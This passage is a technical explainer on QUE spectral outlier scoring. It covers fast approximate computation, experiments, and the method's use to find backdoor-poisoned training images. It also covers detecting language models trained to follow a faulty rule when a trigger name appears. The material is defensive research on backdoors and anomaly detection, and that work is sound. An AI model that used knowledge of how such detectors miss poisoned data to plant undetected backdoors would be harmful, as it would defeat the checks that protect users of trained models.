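The regret argument promises progress only over a whole epoch. The spectral norm may not move for several rounds, as in the example with one bad direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, replaced the exponential with a power of the current covariance and obtained progress in every round. They track the quantity

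Φ = tr(M^(2 log d)),

the sum of the eigenvalues of M, each raised to the power 2 log d. For d = 512 the power is about 12.5. The largest eigenvalue dominates such a sum. Taking the matching root of Φ gives a number between the spectral norm and 1.65 times the spectral norm, whatever d is, so driving Φ down drives the norm down.

The powers also determine how much weight each direction gets. When d = 512, a direction with half the top variance gets about 1/5,700 of the top direction's weight. Only the ratios of the variances matter, so there is no temperature to set and no running sum to keep. Each round draws random directions, biased towards those with high variance, and filters the points along each of them. After filtering, the average variance under the power weights is at most a constant, which makes Φ shrink by a constant factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the guarantees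 as essentially those of QUEScoreFilter, with a more transparent proof.

*Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) gives a filter of this type with an explicit bound on the number of rounds. If the inliers' covariance has spectral norm at most R, the filter reduces the spectral norm of the whole data set's covariance to 5R within O(log² n) rounds. The bound follows from the starting value of Φ, at most d(nR)^(2 log d), and its final value, about 20d(2.8R)^(2 log d). For d = 512 and n = 50,000, the ratio between them is about e¹¹⁹. If every round halved Φ, about 170 rounds would be enough.

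Diakonikolas and colleagues wanted a measure of progress that falls at every step because they were dealing with data in which most points are outliers. The outliers could imitate several plausible inlier groups, so no single answer is possible, and the algorithm returns a short list of candidate means instead. It repeatedly splits the data into overlapping subsets or trims them, which does not fit an argument that needs many consecutive rounds of the same kind. If a fraction p of the points are inliers with variance at most one, some candidate on the list is within order log(1/p)/√p of their mean, where 1/√p is the best possible. The running time is nd multiplied by an arbitrarily small power of n.

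## How can the scores be computed in nearly-linear time?

Computing QUE scores directly, by building the d × d covariance matrix Σ and exponentiating it, takes time of order nd² + d³. A faster method multiplies a limited number of vectors by Σ without building the matrix. Each multiplication takes two passes over the data, and the resulting scores have a small random error. Dong and colleagues use this method to prove that their mean estimator runs in nearly-linear time, and they use a modified form to detect outliers in 8,192 dimensions.

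### The direct method

For most of their experiments, Dong and colleagues formed Σ in memory, exponentiated it with a standard SciPy routine and multiplied each point by the result. With n = 5,000 points in d = 8,192 dimensions, forming Σ takes nd² multiplications, or about 3.4 × 10¹¹. The exponential takes several products of d × d matrices, each requiring d³ multiplications, so six products take 3.3 × 10¹². Scoring the points takes another nd². The total is about 4 × 10¹², or 40 seconds on a machine that does 10¹¹ multiplications a second.

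That is tolerable for scoring a data set once, but the mean estimator may need thousands of rounds, and the running time grows with the cube of d. Memory is also a problem. In double precision, Σ takes up 537 megabytes in 8,192 dimensions and 80 gigabytes in 100,000, and Dong and colleagues' machine had 16 gigabytes of memory.

### A score is a squared length

Write M for the exponent αΣ/‖Σ‖. Because exp(M) = exp(M/2)exp(M/2) and both factors are symmetric,

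(X_i − μ)ᵀ exp(M) (X_i − μ) = ‖exp(M/2)(X_i − μ)‖².

A QUE score is therefore the squared length of a transformed point, divided by tr exp(M), which is the same for every point. This form is useful because random projection roughly preserves lengths (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma).

Let Φ be an r × d matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/r. For any fixed vector u, each of the r coordinates of Φu has variance ‖u‖²/r, so their squares add up to ‖u‖² on average. The standard deviation of this sum is √(2/r)‖u‖², which is 14% of ‖u‖² when r = 100, regardless of d. The probability of a large error falls exponentially with r, so a number of rows proportional to log n is enough to keep the relative errors for all n points within a given tolerance with high probability.

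The approximate score is ‖A(X_i − μ)‖², where A = Φ exp(M/2) has only r rows. Computing A requires applying the exponential to the r rows of Φ instead of to n points. The sum of the squared entries of A also estimates tr exp(M).

### A polynomial in place of the exponential

The exponential of a matrix Y is the infinite sum I + Y + Y²/2 + Y³/6 + …, and cutting it off at degree ℓ leaves a polynomial. Applying the polynomial to a vector v takes ℓ multiplications by Y, because Y²v is Y times Yv and so on. Here Y is a multiple of Σ, and

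Σv = (1/n) Σ_i (X_i − μ) ((X_i − μ)·v),

where the sum on the right runs over the points. The computer takes n inner products and then adds up the points with those numbers as coefficients. This costs 2nd multiplications, or 82 million in the example. Forming Σ would cost as much as 4,096 of these products. If most of the data entries are zero, the products are cheaper still, provided that the code handles the mean separately and doesn't subtract it from every entry.

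The degree needed depends on the largest eigenvalue of Y. With α = 4, Y = M/2 has largest eigenvalue 2. The sum up to degree 5 gives 7.267, which is 1.7% below e² = 7.389. The score uses the square, so the top direction gets 3.3% too little weight. Degree 6 cuts this error to 0.9%, and the errors are smaller for every other direction.

The mean estimator needs a much higher degree, because its exponent can grow by one in every round. Dong and colleagues quote a lemma that bounds the relative error by e^(−ℓ) for any matrix with non-negative eigenvalues, however large. The lemma is false as written. For the number 10, the degree-5 Taylor polynomial gives 1,478, while e¹⁰ is 22,026. *Faster and Simpler Width-Independent Parallel Algorithms for Positive Semidefinite Programming* (2012) includes the missing condition. If the spectral norm of Y is at most κ, about e²κ terms, or ln(2/η) if that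 is more, are enough for a relative error of η. The running time is still nearly linear, because the exponent and the number of terms both stay of order log d. But for d = 8,192, κ can reach about 95 in an epoch of 189 rounds, and the condition then requires about 700 terms.

Chebyshev polynomials can reach the same accuracy at a lower degree. A truncated Taylor sum is very accurate near zero and much worse at the ends of the range, while a Chebyshev approximation spreads its error evenly over the interval. For e^x between −1 and 1, the worst error at degree 5 is about 0.0016 with the Taylor sum and 0.00005 with Chebyshev polynomials.

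For large exponents, the saving in degree can be quadratic, as *An Õ(m/ε^3.5)-Cost Algorithm for Semidefinite Programs with Diagonal Constraints* (2019) notes. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) explains that this is because a polynomial of degree roughly √s can approximate x^s between −1 and 1. *Approximating the Exponential, the Lanczos Method and an Õ(m)-Time Spectral Algorithm* (2011) proves that the degree cannot be much lower. It also gives an alternative, the Lanczos method, which again needs only products with the matrix.

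However, these results measure the error against the largest eigenvalue of the exponential, so a point that lies entirely in low-weight directions could still get a badly wrong score. If every score must be within 10% of its true value, the degree has to grow in proportion to the exponent, and Chebyshev polynomials reduce it by only a constant factor.

### The steps and their cost

1. Compute μ, and estimate ‖Σ‖ by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by Σ and rescales it. Twenty products cost 1.6 × 10⁹ multiplications in the example.
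2. Draw the random matrix Φ with r rows.
3. Apply the polynomial to each row of Φ to get A. This costs 2ℓrnd.
4. For each point, multiply X_i − μ by A and add up the squares of the r results. This costs rnd for all the points.
5. Divide by the sum of the squared entries of A, unless only the ranking matters.

*A Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Beyond-Worst-Case Graph Clustering* (2024) uses the same combination of a truncated series and a random projection because, there too, just writing down the matrix takes quadratic time and exponentiating it is slow.

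The next table gives the total cost for 5,000 points in 8,192 dimensions, with ten products per row.

| Rows r | Typical error of a score | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 14% | 8.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 4,500 | 2.1% | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| Direct method | none | 4.0 × 10¹² |

The last sketch in the table has the number of rows needed to keep all 5,000 scores within 10% with probability 99%, and it takes as much computation as the direct method. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the constant in front of log n is more than 500. This constant is so large because the number of rows grows with the inverse square of the tolerance.

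The published proof has an even stricter requirement. The projection must preserve squared lengths within 1%, which would take about 450,000 rows, and a projection to more rows than there are dimensions saves no work. Allowing the projection most of the 10% error brings the number back to 4,500, but even then the guaranteed version saves work only on larger data. With 100,000 points in 100,000 dimensions, it needs about 5,700 rows and roughly a seventh of the direct method's multiplications.

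In round t of the mean estimator, the exponent contains t covariance matrices, one for each set of weights so far. Dong and colleagues multiply by each matrix in turn, so round t takes t times as much computation as the first. The code can avoid this because each covariance is a weighted sum of the matrices X_iX_iᵀ minus a correction for the mean. It can add up each point's weights over the rounds and make a single pass over the points, followed by t quick corrections.

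### Is 10% accurate enough?

The proofs tolerate an error of 10% because they depend on total scores. Without any error, the bound on the inliers' share of the total would be about 8.3%. The earlier bound of 11% allows for three such errors, and 1DFilter works with any share up to 12.5%.

The version for well-behaved data also divides by the estimated trace. Without this step, a 10% error in an average score of 1.024 would be much larger than the excess of 0.024 that the algorithm has to measure in the first round on the two-group data set. If the projection overestimates all lengths by 5%, it overestimates the trace by about 5% too, and the errors cancel. Dong and colleagues prove that the remaining error in the excess is at most 10% of the excess plus 5% of ‖M(w) − I‖. In the example, the second term is 0.07, well below the 0.26 at which the filter acts.

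An error of 10% in each score can swap two points in the ranking only if their true scores differ by less than a factor of 1.21. In the two-group data set with α = 4, the weaker group's scores average twice the inliers', so the approximation does limited harm. That group's separation is 5.4 with exact scores, and falls to about 5.2 with 1,000 rows, 4.3 with 100 and 2.1 with ten.

Outliers can be easy to find with exact scores even when their scores differ from those of inliers by less than 10%. In 8,192 dimensions, the squared norms of Gaussian inliers have a standard deviation of only 1.6% of their mean, so an outlier whose squared norm is 10% above average is more than six standard deviations above the mean. After a projection to 100 dimensions, it is only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean.

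The projection therefore needs several times as many rows as there are directions sharing the weight. A convenient count of those directions is 1/(p_1² + … + p_d²), because the inliers' exact scores vary by a fraction equal to √2 divided by the square root of this count. With a single outlier direction in 8,192 dimensions, exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖) at α = 4 spreads the weight over at least 6,000 directions by this count, so a projection to 100 rows adds far more noise than the variation already in the exact scores. The projection works much better at a larger α. At α = 0 it is unnecessary, since the scores are squared norms, which take only nd multiplications to compute.

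### The version that Dong and colleagues ran

For outlier detection, Dong and colleagues use Chebyshev polynomials, of degree 5 in their tests. When the exponent is too large for the interval from −1 to 1, they use scaling and squaring, which relies on the identity exp(Y) = exp(Y/2)². With α = 4, M/2 has norm 2, so the code can halve it once and apply the polynomial twice, which takes ten products per row.

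The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are never negative, so the polynomial doesn't need to cover the negative half of the interval from −1 to 1. *Fast Multiscale Diffusion on Graphs* (2021) handles a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 by shifting the polynomials to that range. With the same kind of shift here, degree 5 would be enough without any halving, giving a worst error of about 0.0001. Only the polynomial's coefficients depend on α, so the same products can be reused for several values of α.

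In theory, Dong and colleagues replace the Gaussian matrix Φ with a structured one that can be applied using fast Fourier methods. In practice, they used ordinary matrix multiplication. The structured matrix would have saved little time, because multiplying by Σ takes up most of the running time.

They tested this version on synthetic data in 128 dimensions, with outliers in 3, 6 and 10 directions, and in 8,192 dimensions, with 12 and 15 directions. The approximate scores improved on both the squared norm and the top eigenvector. As with exact scores, the largest improvement over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions, and the scores moved from one older rule to the other as α increased. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much accuracy the approximation loses. Measuring that would require comparing exact and approximate scores for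 the same points, which would have taken little computation in 128 dimensions.

They also give no running times. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Dong and colleagues' paper asked for them, noting that speed was the main theoretical claim, and also asked for a comparison with slower but stronger methods.

### Approximate whitening

Whitening needs the inverse square root of the d × d covariance of a clean sample, which brings back the computing time that the fast method saves. Dong and colleagues approximate whitening by computing only the top 30% of that covariance's eigenvectors, rescaling the data along those directions and leaving the others unchanged.

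Their formula for this step mistakenly multiplies the data by 1/λ_j along each eigenvector v_j, which corresponds to the inverse of the covariance. Whitening needs 1/√λ_j, which the paper's introduction gives correctly. If the inliers have variance 9 along some direction, multiplying by 1/3 gives variance 1, as it should. Multiplying by 1/9 gives variance 1/9, so the direction along which the inliers varied most ends up with one of the smallest variances, and outliers there are harder to see.

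Leaving 70% of the directions unchanged is safe only if the inliers' variance along them is already close to one. Pixel values from 1 to 256 could easily have variances far above one in those directions, which would then get most of the weight. Dividing the data by a constant first prevents this if the constant makes the largest variance in those directions one. But outliers can still go undetected in directions where the inliers vary very little, and Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned images often lie in such directions.

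The saving is also only a constant factor, because the time for whitening still grows with d². With d = 8,192, the top 30% means 2,458 eigenvectors, and applying them to 5,000 points takes about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, more than twice as many as scoring with 100 rows. Keeping a fixed number of eigenvectors, say 50, would make whitening nearly linear, but the result would be cruder.

Dong and colleagues tested the 30% version with the approximate scores on the images with dead pixels, where 30% is about 307 of 1,024 eigenvectors. They report that this combination still noticeably improved on the older scores.

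### When to use the direct method

With 5,000 points, 100 rows and ten products per row, the two methods need about the same amount of computation at 700 dimensions. In lower dimensions, the direct method needs less and has no random error. It can also supply all the eigenvalues, which help in choosing α.

Defences against poisoned training data usually fall in this range. Hayase and colleagues worked with 4,096-dimensional representations and 5,000 clean examples per class. That was too few examples to estimate the clean covariance reliably, so they reduced the dimension before whitening and scoring. Wang and colleagues used 32 dimensions, where forming the covariance of 5,000 points takes about 5 million multiplications and storing it takes 8 kilobytes, so a fast approximation would save almost no time or memory.

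When the data has fewer points than dimensions, the scores can also be computed faster without the projection's approximation. At most n eigenvalues of Σ are then above zero, and the n × n table of inner products between centred points determines all of them, along with every point's projections on their eigenvectors. All other directions share one weight, so the rest of the score can be computed from the squared norm. For 5,000 points in 8,192 dimensions, building the table takes 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, and finding its eigenvectors takes several times n³ more, where n³ is 1.25 × 10¹¹. The total is several times less than the direct method takes.

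## How well does it find outliers in experiments?

QUE scoring works best when the inliers vary about equally in every direction and the outliers form several groups, each shifted in a different direction. When each outlier lies far from every other point, nearest-neighbour methods do much better. Most of the evidence comes from tests that Dong, Hopkins and Li designed themselves in 2019. Two studies from 2025 add independent results, one on estimating averages and one on spotting unusual answers from language models.

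### Three data sets with planted outliers

To know in advance which points were outliers, Dong and colleagues planted them in three kinds of data.

The first kind is synthetic, with 1,000 to 10,000 points in 128 dimensions. The inliers are Gaussian with variance one in every direction. The outliers form k groups, each on its own coordinate axis. Half of each group lies on each side of the mean, at distance C√(k/ε) from it, where C is about 1. The outliers scatter very little around these positions.

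The second kind mixes texts. The inliers are about a thousand words from a random section of a Sherlock Holmes book, and the outliers are the words in the opening paragraphs of k Wikipedia articles. GloVe, a published table of word vectors, maps each word to a point in 100 dimensions. Because it has one vector per word, a word that appears in both texts, such as "the", is the same point in both, and no score can tell which text a copy came from. If such words stay in the data, even the best possible method has a ROCAUC below 1.

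The third kind consists of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, using only the red values of their 1,024 pixels. The inliers are about 4,500 random photographs. The outliers are about 500 others, split into k groups. Every photograph in a group has the same randomly chosen pixel set to the same randomly chosen value, like a dead pixel in a camera. These counts imply 10% outliers, but the caption to the results gives 20% for all plots, so one of the two percentages is probably wrong.

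Dong and colleagues compared QUE at α = 4 with six other scores:

- the squared norm;
- the top-eigenvector score;
- a nearest-neighbour score, which is high for points far from the points closest to them;
- local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point and around its neighbours;
- isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of random coordinates and gives high scores to points that end up alone after few splits;
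- elliptic envelope, which fits an ellipsoid to the most concentrated part of the data and measures how far outside it a point lies.

On the synthetic data, only QUE and the top-eigenvector score did well, and QUE's lead over the top-eigenvector score grew with k. Dong and colleagues also report that QUE with α = 4 consistently improved on the baselines on the real data. Each result averages only three or four runs. A standard deviation estimated from so few runs can easily be wrong by 40% or 50%, so the error bars are reliable for comparing methods only where the gaps are wide.

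The tests also favour the method by design. Dong and colleagues say they aimed it at data in which outliers are hard to detect individually but together distort the mean and covariance, and all three data sets are of this type.

### Why most methods fail on the synthetic data

The outliers in the synthetic data lie closer to the mean than the inliers do. With ε = 0.2 and C = 1, their distance from the mean is 3.9 for k = 3 and 7.1 for k = 10, while a typical inlier's is 11.3. The squared norm therefore ranks nearly every outlier below nearly every inlier, which gives a ROCAUC close to 0. Reversing the ranking would make it almost perfect, but a user without labels has no reason to do that.

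The outliers' short length also affects QUE, because QUE gives some weight to the ordinary directions, which add to the inliers' scores but not to the outliers'. The next table gives the ROCAUC calculated from the recipe for the data, assuming equal groups, C = 1 and a known covariance. The variance is then 1.8 along each outlier axis and 0.8 along the others. The last two columns use the two versions of the exponent in the 2019 paper.

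| k | Squared norm | Top eigenvector | QUE, exp(4Σ) | QUE, exp(4Σ/‖Σ‖) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top eigenvector does worse as k grows, which agrees with the widening gap in the experiments. If one group is clearly larger than the others, the top eigenvector picks out only that group, and the ROCAUC falls towards 1/k.

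The scaled version of QUE fails at k = 3 because an inlier's small scores on all the axes add up to slightly more than an outlier's score on its own axis. If an ordinary axis has weight 1, each outlier axis has a weight of about 9.2. An outlier's squared distance is 15, so it scores about 138. An inlier averages about 153, of which 125 comes from the ordinary axes and 28 from the three outlier axes. The reported improvements at α = 4 therefore suggest that the code used exp(αΣ), or that C was somewhat above 1. Moving the outliers 20% further out raises the 0.32 to about 0.99, so the result depends heavily on a constant that the paper gives only approximately.

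With 1,000 points, chance raises the largest variance among the ordinary directions from 0.8 to about 1.5. That is close to 1.8, so the real results with the smallest samples should be worse than those in the table.

Because the groups lie on the coordinate axes, ranking points by their largest coordinate would also solve the harder cases. With k = 10, every outlier has one coordinate about 7 standard deviations from the mean, while an inlier's largest coordinate, out of 128, is usually around 3.

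### Whitening with clean data

The synthetic inliers need no whitening. Dong and colleagues estimated the whitening for the texts from another random, clean section of Sherlock Holmes, and for the photographs from about 5,000 fresh, clean CIFAR-10 images.

Whitening probably matters a lot for dead pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the rest of the image predicts any one pixel fairly well. Suppose a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 60 across photographs, but the other pixels predict it to within 10. Changing the pixel by 60 is unremarkable in the raw data, but it moves the whitened photograph by 6 units, because whitening in effect divides the change by the prediction error of 10. Without whitening, the directions with the most variance would mostly reflect broad patterns such as overall brightness, and QUE would give them the most weight.

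Using a clean sample requires data that resemble the inliers and contain no outliers. If the sample contains the same outliers in the same proportion, whitening gives their directions variance one and hides them. If it comes from a different source, such as another novelist, the method may mistake differences between the two sources for signs of outliers. In the 2019 tests, the clean sample came from the same book or image collection as the inliers, so they matched about as closely as possible.

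Estimating the whitening from a finite sample also adds noise. With 5,000 Gaussian points in 1,024 dimensions and perfect whitening, chance alone produces variances of up to about 2.1. Estimating the whitening from another 5,000 clean points raises that limit to about 4.1, according to a standard formula from random-matrix theory. The clean-data cutoff of (1 + √(d/n))² is therefore too low when the whitening is estimated, and a user who relies on it would see outlier directions that don't exist.

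### Where nearest neighbours win

QUE scoring did worse than the squared norm on InternetAds, a data set of internet advertisements used in an earlier comparison of outlier detectors. Dong and colleagues used the version with 10% outliers and did no whitening or other preprocessing, to stay close to the earlier study's setting.

| Method | ROCAUC on InternetAds |
|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | 0.539 |
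| QUE, α = 4 | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| Squared norm | 0.723 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.855 |

QUE did better than the top eigenvector method but worse than every other method. To explain this, Dong and colleagues computed each point's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. In InternetAds, nearly all points with an average above 15 are outliers, so this distance alone identifies many outliers.

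In the synthetic data, every inlier is much further from its neighbours than any outlier is. Two Gaussian inliers in 128 dimensions have a typical squared distance of 256, whereas two outliers on the same side of the same axis differ only by their small scatter. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, their squared distance is about 2.6. A method that scores points by their isolation will therefore give inliers higher outlier scores than the true outliers.

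This contrast limits what we can conclude from either result. The nearest-neighbour methods fail on the synthetic data because the planted outliers form tight clumps, and the spectral methods fail on InternetAds because its outliers are isolated from each other.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the missing whitening. A whitened run would have helped separate the two explanations, but it needs a clean sample of advertisement data. Dong and colleagues present their method as a complement to existing ones, and running both kinds of detector seems sensible when the kind of outlier is unknown.

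### Averages from few data points

Cullen Anderson and Jeff Phillips ran a much broader comparison in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. They measured how far each estimate of the mean lies from the true mean, which tests outlier scoring indirectly. They focused on data with about as many dimensions as points, or more. Most experiments used 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% outliers, and averaged five runs.

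Their version of the QUE method is simpler than QUEScoreFilter. In each round it computes the scores with α = 4 and deletes the highest-scoring points (half the expected outlier fraction, so 5% here), repeating until the top eigenvalue falls below a threshold. They compared it with about ten other estimators, including the plain mean, coordinate-wise and geometric medians, a median of means (the coordinate-wise median of the averages of ten subsets), the top-eigenvector filter, and a method by Lai, Rao and Vempala that repeatedly halves the number of dimensions. Two others search directly for weights that make the covariance small, by gradient descent or by semidefinite programming. The benchmark to aim for is the mean of the inliers alone.

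They first tried a threshold of 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. They took it from the code for the earlier filter because the 2019 theorem doesn't specify its constants. With as many points as dimensions, random variation alone gives the covariance of clean Gaussian data a top eigenvalue of about 4, which is above the threshold, so the method never stops deleting points. In 500 dimensions, the top eigenvalue for clean data would fall below 1.69 only with about 5,500 points or more.

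They replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)² and set t = 10, which gives a threshold of about 6.0 for 500 points in 500 dimensions. This had a large effect on Gaussian inliers.

| Estimator | Error, 500 points | Seconds, 500 points | Error, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 0.0002 | 2.74 |
| QUE, old threshold | 20.81 | 2.70 | 20.88 |
| QUE, new threshold | 1.04 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
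| Top-eigenvector filter, old threshold | 13.49 | 0.48 | 17.06 |
| Top-eigenvector filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 0.20 | 1.69 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 82 | 1.68 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.76 |
| Semidefinite programming, new threshold | 1.17 | 1,183 | 1.67 |

The old threshold left almost no data, since its error of 20.81 is close to √500 ≈ 22.4, the typical distance of a single point from the true mean. The new version's error of 1.04 is about what the 450 inliers alone should give, √(500/450) ≈ 1.05. With 200 points, the inliers alone should give an error of about 1.67, and five of the methods come within 0.1 of that.

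Anderson and Phillips conclude that QUE consistently did best on roughly Gaussian data. The table supports a weaker claim, because the new QUE version, the filter and gradient descent differ by 0.04 or less, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. The outliers in these tests are also easy to find for any method that uses the covariance. In one main design, they form a tight cluster at distance √d, which adds about 45 to the variance in a single direction. This probably explains why Anderson and Phillips saw little change for α between 0.5 and 200.

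The new threshold could miss a weaker cluster of outliers. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, the outliers could shift the mean by roughly 0.65 before the top eigenvalue reached 6.0. That shift is smaller than the sampling error of about 1, so missing them doesn't reduce accuracy much, but a user might want to find them for other reasons.

### Embeddings from real models

The methods differed much more on real data. Anderson and Phillips used ChatGPT to write 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means a branch of study. They ran the sentences through four language models, which give a word a different vector in each context, and collected the 384- to 768-dimensional vectors for "field". The farmland vectors were the inliers, and the study vectors replaced 0 to 45% of them.

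The thresholds assume that the inliers have variance one in every direction, so Anderson and Phillips first rescaled the data to make the average variance one. Unlike whitening, this doesn't correct differences in variance between directions. On all four models, the QUE method nearly matched the mean of the inliers, while the top-eigenvector filter failed badly. A much simpler procedure, which deletes the points furthest from a rough first estimate, did about as well as QUE on three of the models.

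To get this result, Anderson and Phillips also had to stop QUE once it had deleted more than twice the expected fraction of outliers, whatever the eigenvalues were. With 10% outliers, this takes about five rounds. Without the rule, QUE's error was significantly larger than the plain mean's, because the inliers themselves had too much variance in some directions and QUE kept deleting them.

The stopping rule makes the result depend on knowing the outlier fraction. In these experiments, Anderson and Phillips set the expected fraction equal to the true one. Their checks on synthetic data suggest that an overestimate does little harm, but the rule almost never triggered in those checks, so they are weak evidence about embeddings.

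The comparison provides some evidence that the QUE scores themselves help. The filter deletes points by comparing their projections with a Gaussian distribution, so its failure could come from that deletion rule. Adding the same stopping rule improved the filter only slightly. Anderson and Phillips also tried deletion rules that don't assume a Gaussian, which improved the filter on clean embeddings but not meaningfully on corrupted ones. The filter's reliance on a single direction is therefore a likely cause of its failure.

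Two further tests gave similar results. In one, the inliers were 2,048-dimensional vectors of cat pictures from an image model, and the outliers were vectors of dog pictures. QUE came close to the mean of the inliers. In the other, the inliers were GloVe vectors of pleasant words and the outliers were vectors of unpleasant words, with only 100 points in 300 dimensions. QUE clearly beat the plain mean there too, but did not get as close to the mean of the inliers.

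### Where the gain disappeared

Anderson and Phillips found that no method was noticeably better than the plain mean on uncorrupted Gaussian data, or significantly better on uncorrupted embeddings. Without corruption, an estimator that looks for outliers has nothing to gain and can lose accuracy by deleting inliers.

The gain also vanished when the adversary only removed points. Anderson and Phillips deleted the most extreme inliers in one direction, and no method beat the plain mean of the remaining points. Scoring can't help much here, since the remaining points are all inliers and the deletion lowers the variance in that direction.

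Results with Laplace or Poisson inliers were almost the same as with Gaussian ones. With inliers from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which often produces extreme values, QUE beat even the mean of the inliers, but the filter and Lai, Rao and Vempala's method were consistently better than QUE. QUE's error also varied a lot in some settings.

QUE did not do best on inliers from three equal Gaussian clusters either, and its error was high in some settings. The cluster centres lie on one line, and in 500 dimensions the inliers' variance along that line is about 334. Rescaling reduces this to about 200, still far above any threshold designed for a single Gaussian cluster, so QUE treats the spread between clusters as a sign of outliers. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method did best here at outlier fractions of up to about 20%.

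### Unusual answers from language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, describes a test that is closer to outlier detection. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors then had to use the models' internal activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

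The detectors had a trusted set of easy questions with names from the first list. The test questions were harder and used names that did not appear in the trusted set. For the QUE score, Johnston and colleagues whitened the test activations using the covariance of the trusted ones. Unlike in the 2019 experiments, the anomalous points were not rare.

QUE's average ROCAUC was 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the same activations, distance from the trusted mean after whitening scored 0.816 and 0.741, and local outlier factor scored 0.846 and 0.762. These comparisons favor QUE because only QUE used the unlabelled test data to find directions with excess variance.

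Another method that used the unlabelled test data, a ratio of likelihoods under two fitted Gaussians, averaged 0.828 on Mistral. Even this is probably not a fair comparison with QUE's average of 0.936, which seems to combine scores from several layers of the network, whereas the likelihood ratio has only layer-by-layer results. QUE's lead is smaller when the two are compared layer by layer, with an average of 0.919 against 0.879 on addition problems, 0.892 against 0.838 on a question about which hemisphere a city is in, and 0.630 against 0.534 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

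The data set mattered more than the choice of detector. Most detectors did well on arithmetic tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged close to chance on judging sentiment and comparing city populations, although the model had learned the faulty rules for both. The results of whitened distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across data sets and layers. Johnston and colleagues found that detection generally worked where the average activations for the two kinds of prompt were well separated.

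## What does it add to the search for poisoned training examples?

QUE scoring finds poisoned images better than the earlier method of ranking images by their top-eigenvector score. In the published tests, however, most of the gain over that method comes from whitening the data with a covariance that the poisoned images have not distorted. SPECTRE, the defence by Hayase and colleagues whose two-pixel and three-pixel tests appeared above, combines this whitening with QUE scoring.

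### How a backdoor leaves a trace

The poisoned images in a backdoor attack share a trigger and the label of a target class. Each layer of an image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training strengthens the signals that help predict the label. The trigger always comes with the target label, so it predicts that label very well and its signal grows through the network. By the later layers, the images with the target label tend to form two groups, a large clean one and a small poisoned one with a different average representation.

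In the defence from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the defender trains a network on the suspect data and then looks for this displacement in each class separately.

1. Take the representations of all images with that label from one of the later layers, and subtract their mean.
2. Compute each image's top-eigenvector score.
3. Remove the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones.

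The defender then retrains the network from scratch on what is left. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In the main results, when 500 poisoned images were added to a class, the removal step left at most seven of them. The retrained network misclassified triggered images about as often as a network trained without poison. Scoring the raw pixels did not work, because photographs differ from one another so much that a single altered pixel does not stand out.

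Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of both groups in every direction, and let ε be the poisoned fraction. A lemma shows that if the groups' centres are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, some cutoff on the score misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. The proof uses the extra variance ε(1 − ε)D² that a group at distance D creates. When this is large compared with σ², the top eigenvector must point mostly along the line between the centres. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then limits how many points can lie far from their own centre.

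The method can work even when real representations don't meet the lemma's condition. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the lemma requires a distance of about 8.1σ. Tran and colleagues report that poisoned planes moved the average representation of the bird class by 6.2 units, which puts the centres of the clean and poisoned images about 68 units apart. The largest standard deviation among clean birds works out at about 17, so the distance is only 4σ. For poisoned cars in the cat class it is 5.6σ. The lemma's requirement comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for much heavier tails than these data probably have.

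The condition's weak point is that σ refers to the direction in which the data vary most. If clean images differ a lot in some way unrelated to the trigger, σ grows and the condition gets harder to meet, even though the poisoned images have not changed.

### Why the whitening must ignore the poison

Poisoned images often differ from clean ones in directions where clean images vary little. When Hayase and colleagues plotted the data from a two-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images along the two directions of largest variance, the poisoned and clean images were thoroughly mixed.

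A made-up example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose the clean representations have 100 dimensions, with variance 1 along one axis and variance 9 along each of the other 99. Poisoned images make up 5% of the data and scatter in the same way, but their mean is 8 units from the clean mean along the low-variance axis. The table gives the separation of the poisoned group, measured as before in standard deviations of the inliers' scores. QUE uses exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖) with α = 4.

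| Whitening | Variance on the quiet axis | Variance on the others | Top eigenvector | QUE | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Covariance of all the points | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Covariance of the clean points | 4.04 | 1 | 35 | 33 | 4.1 |

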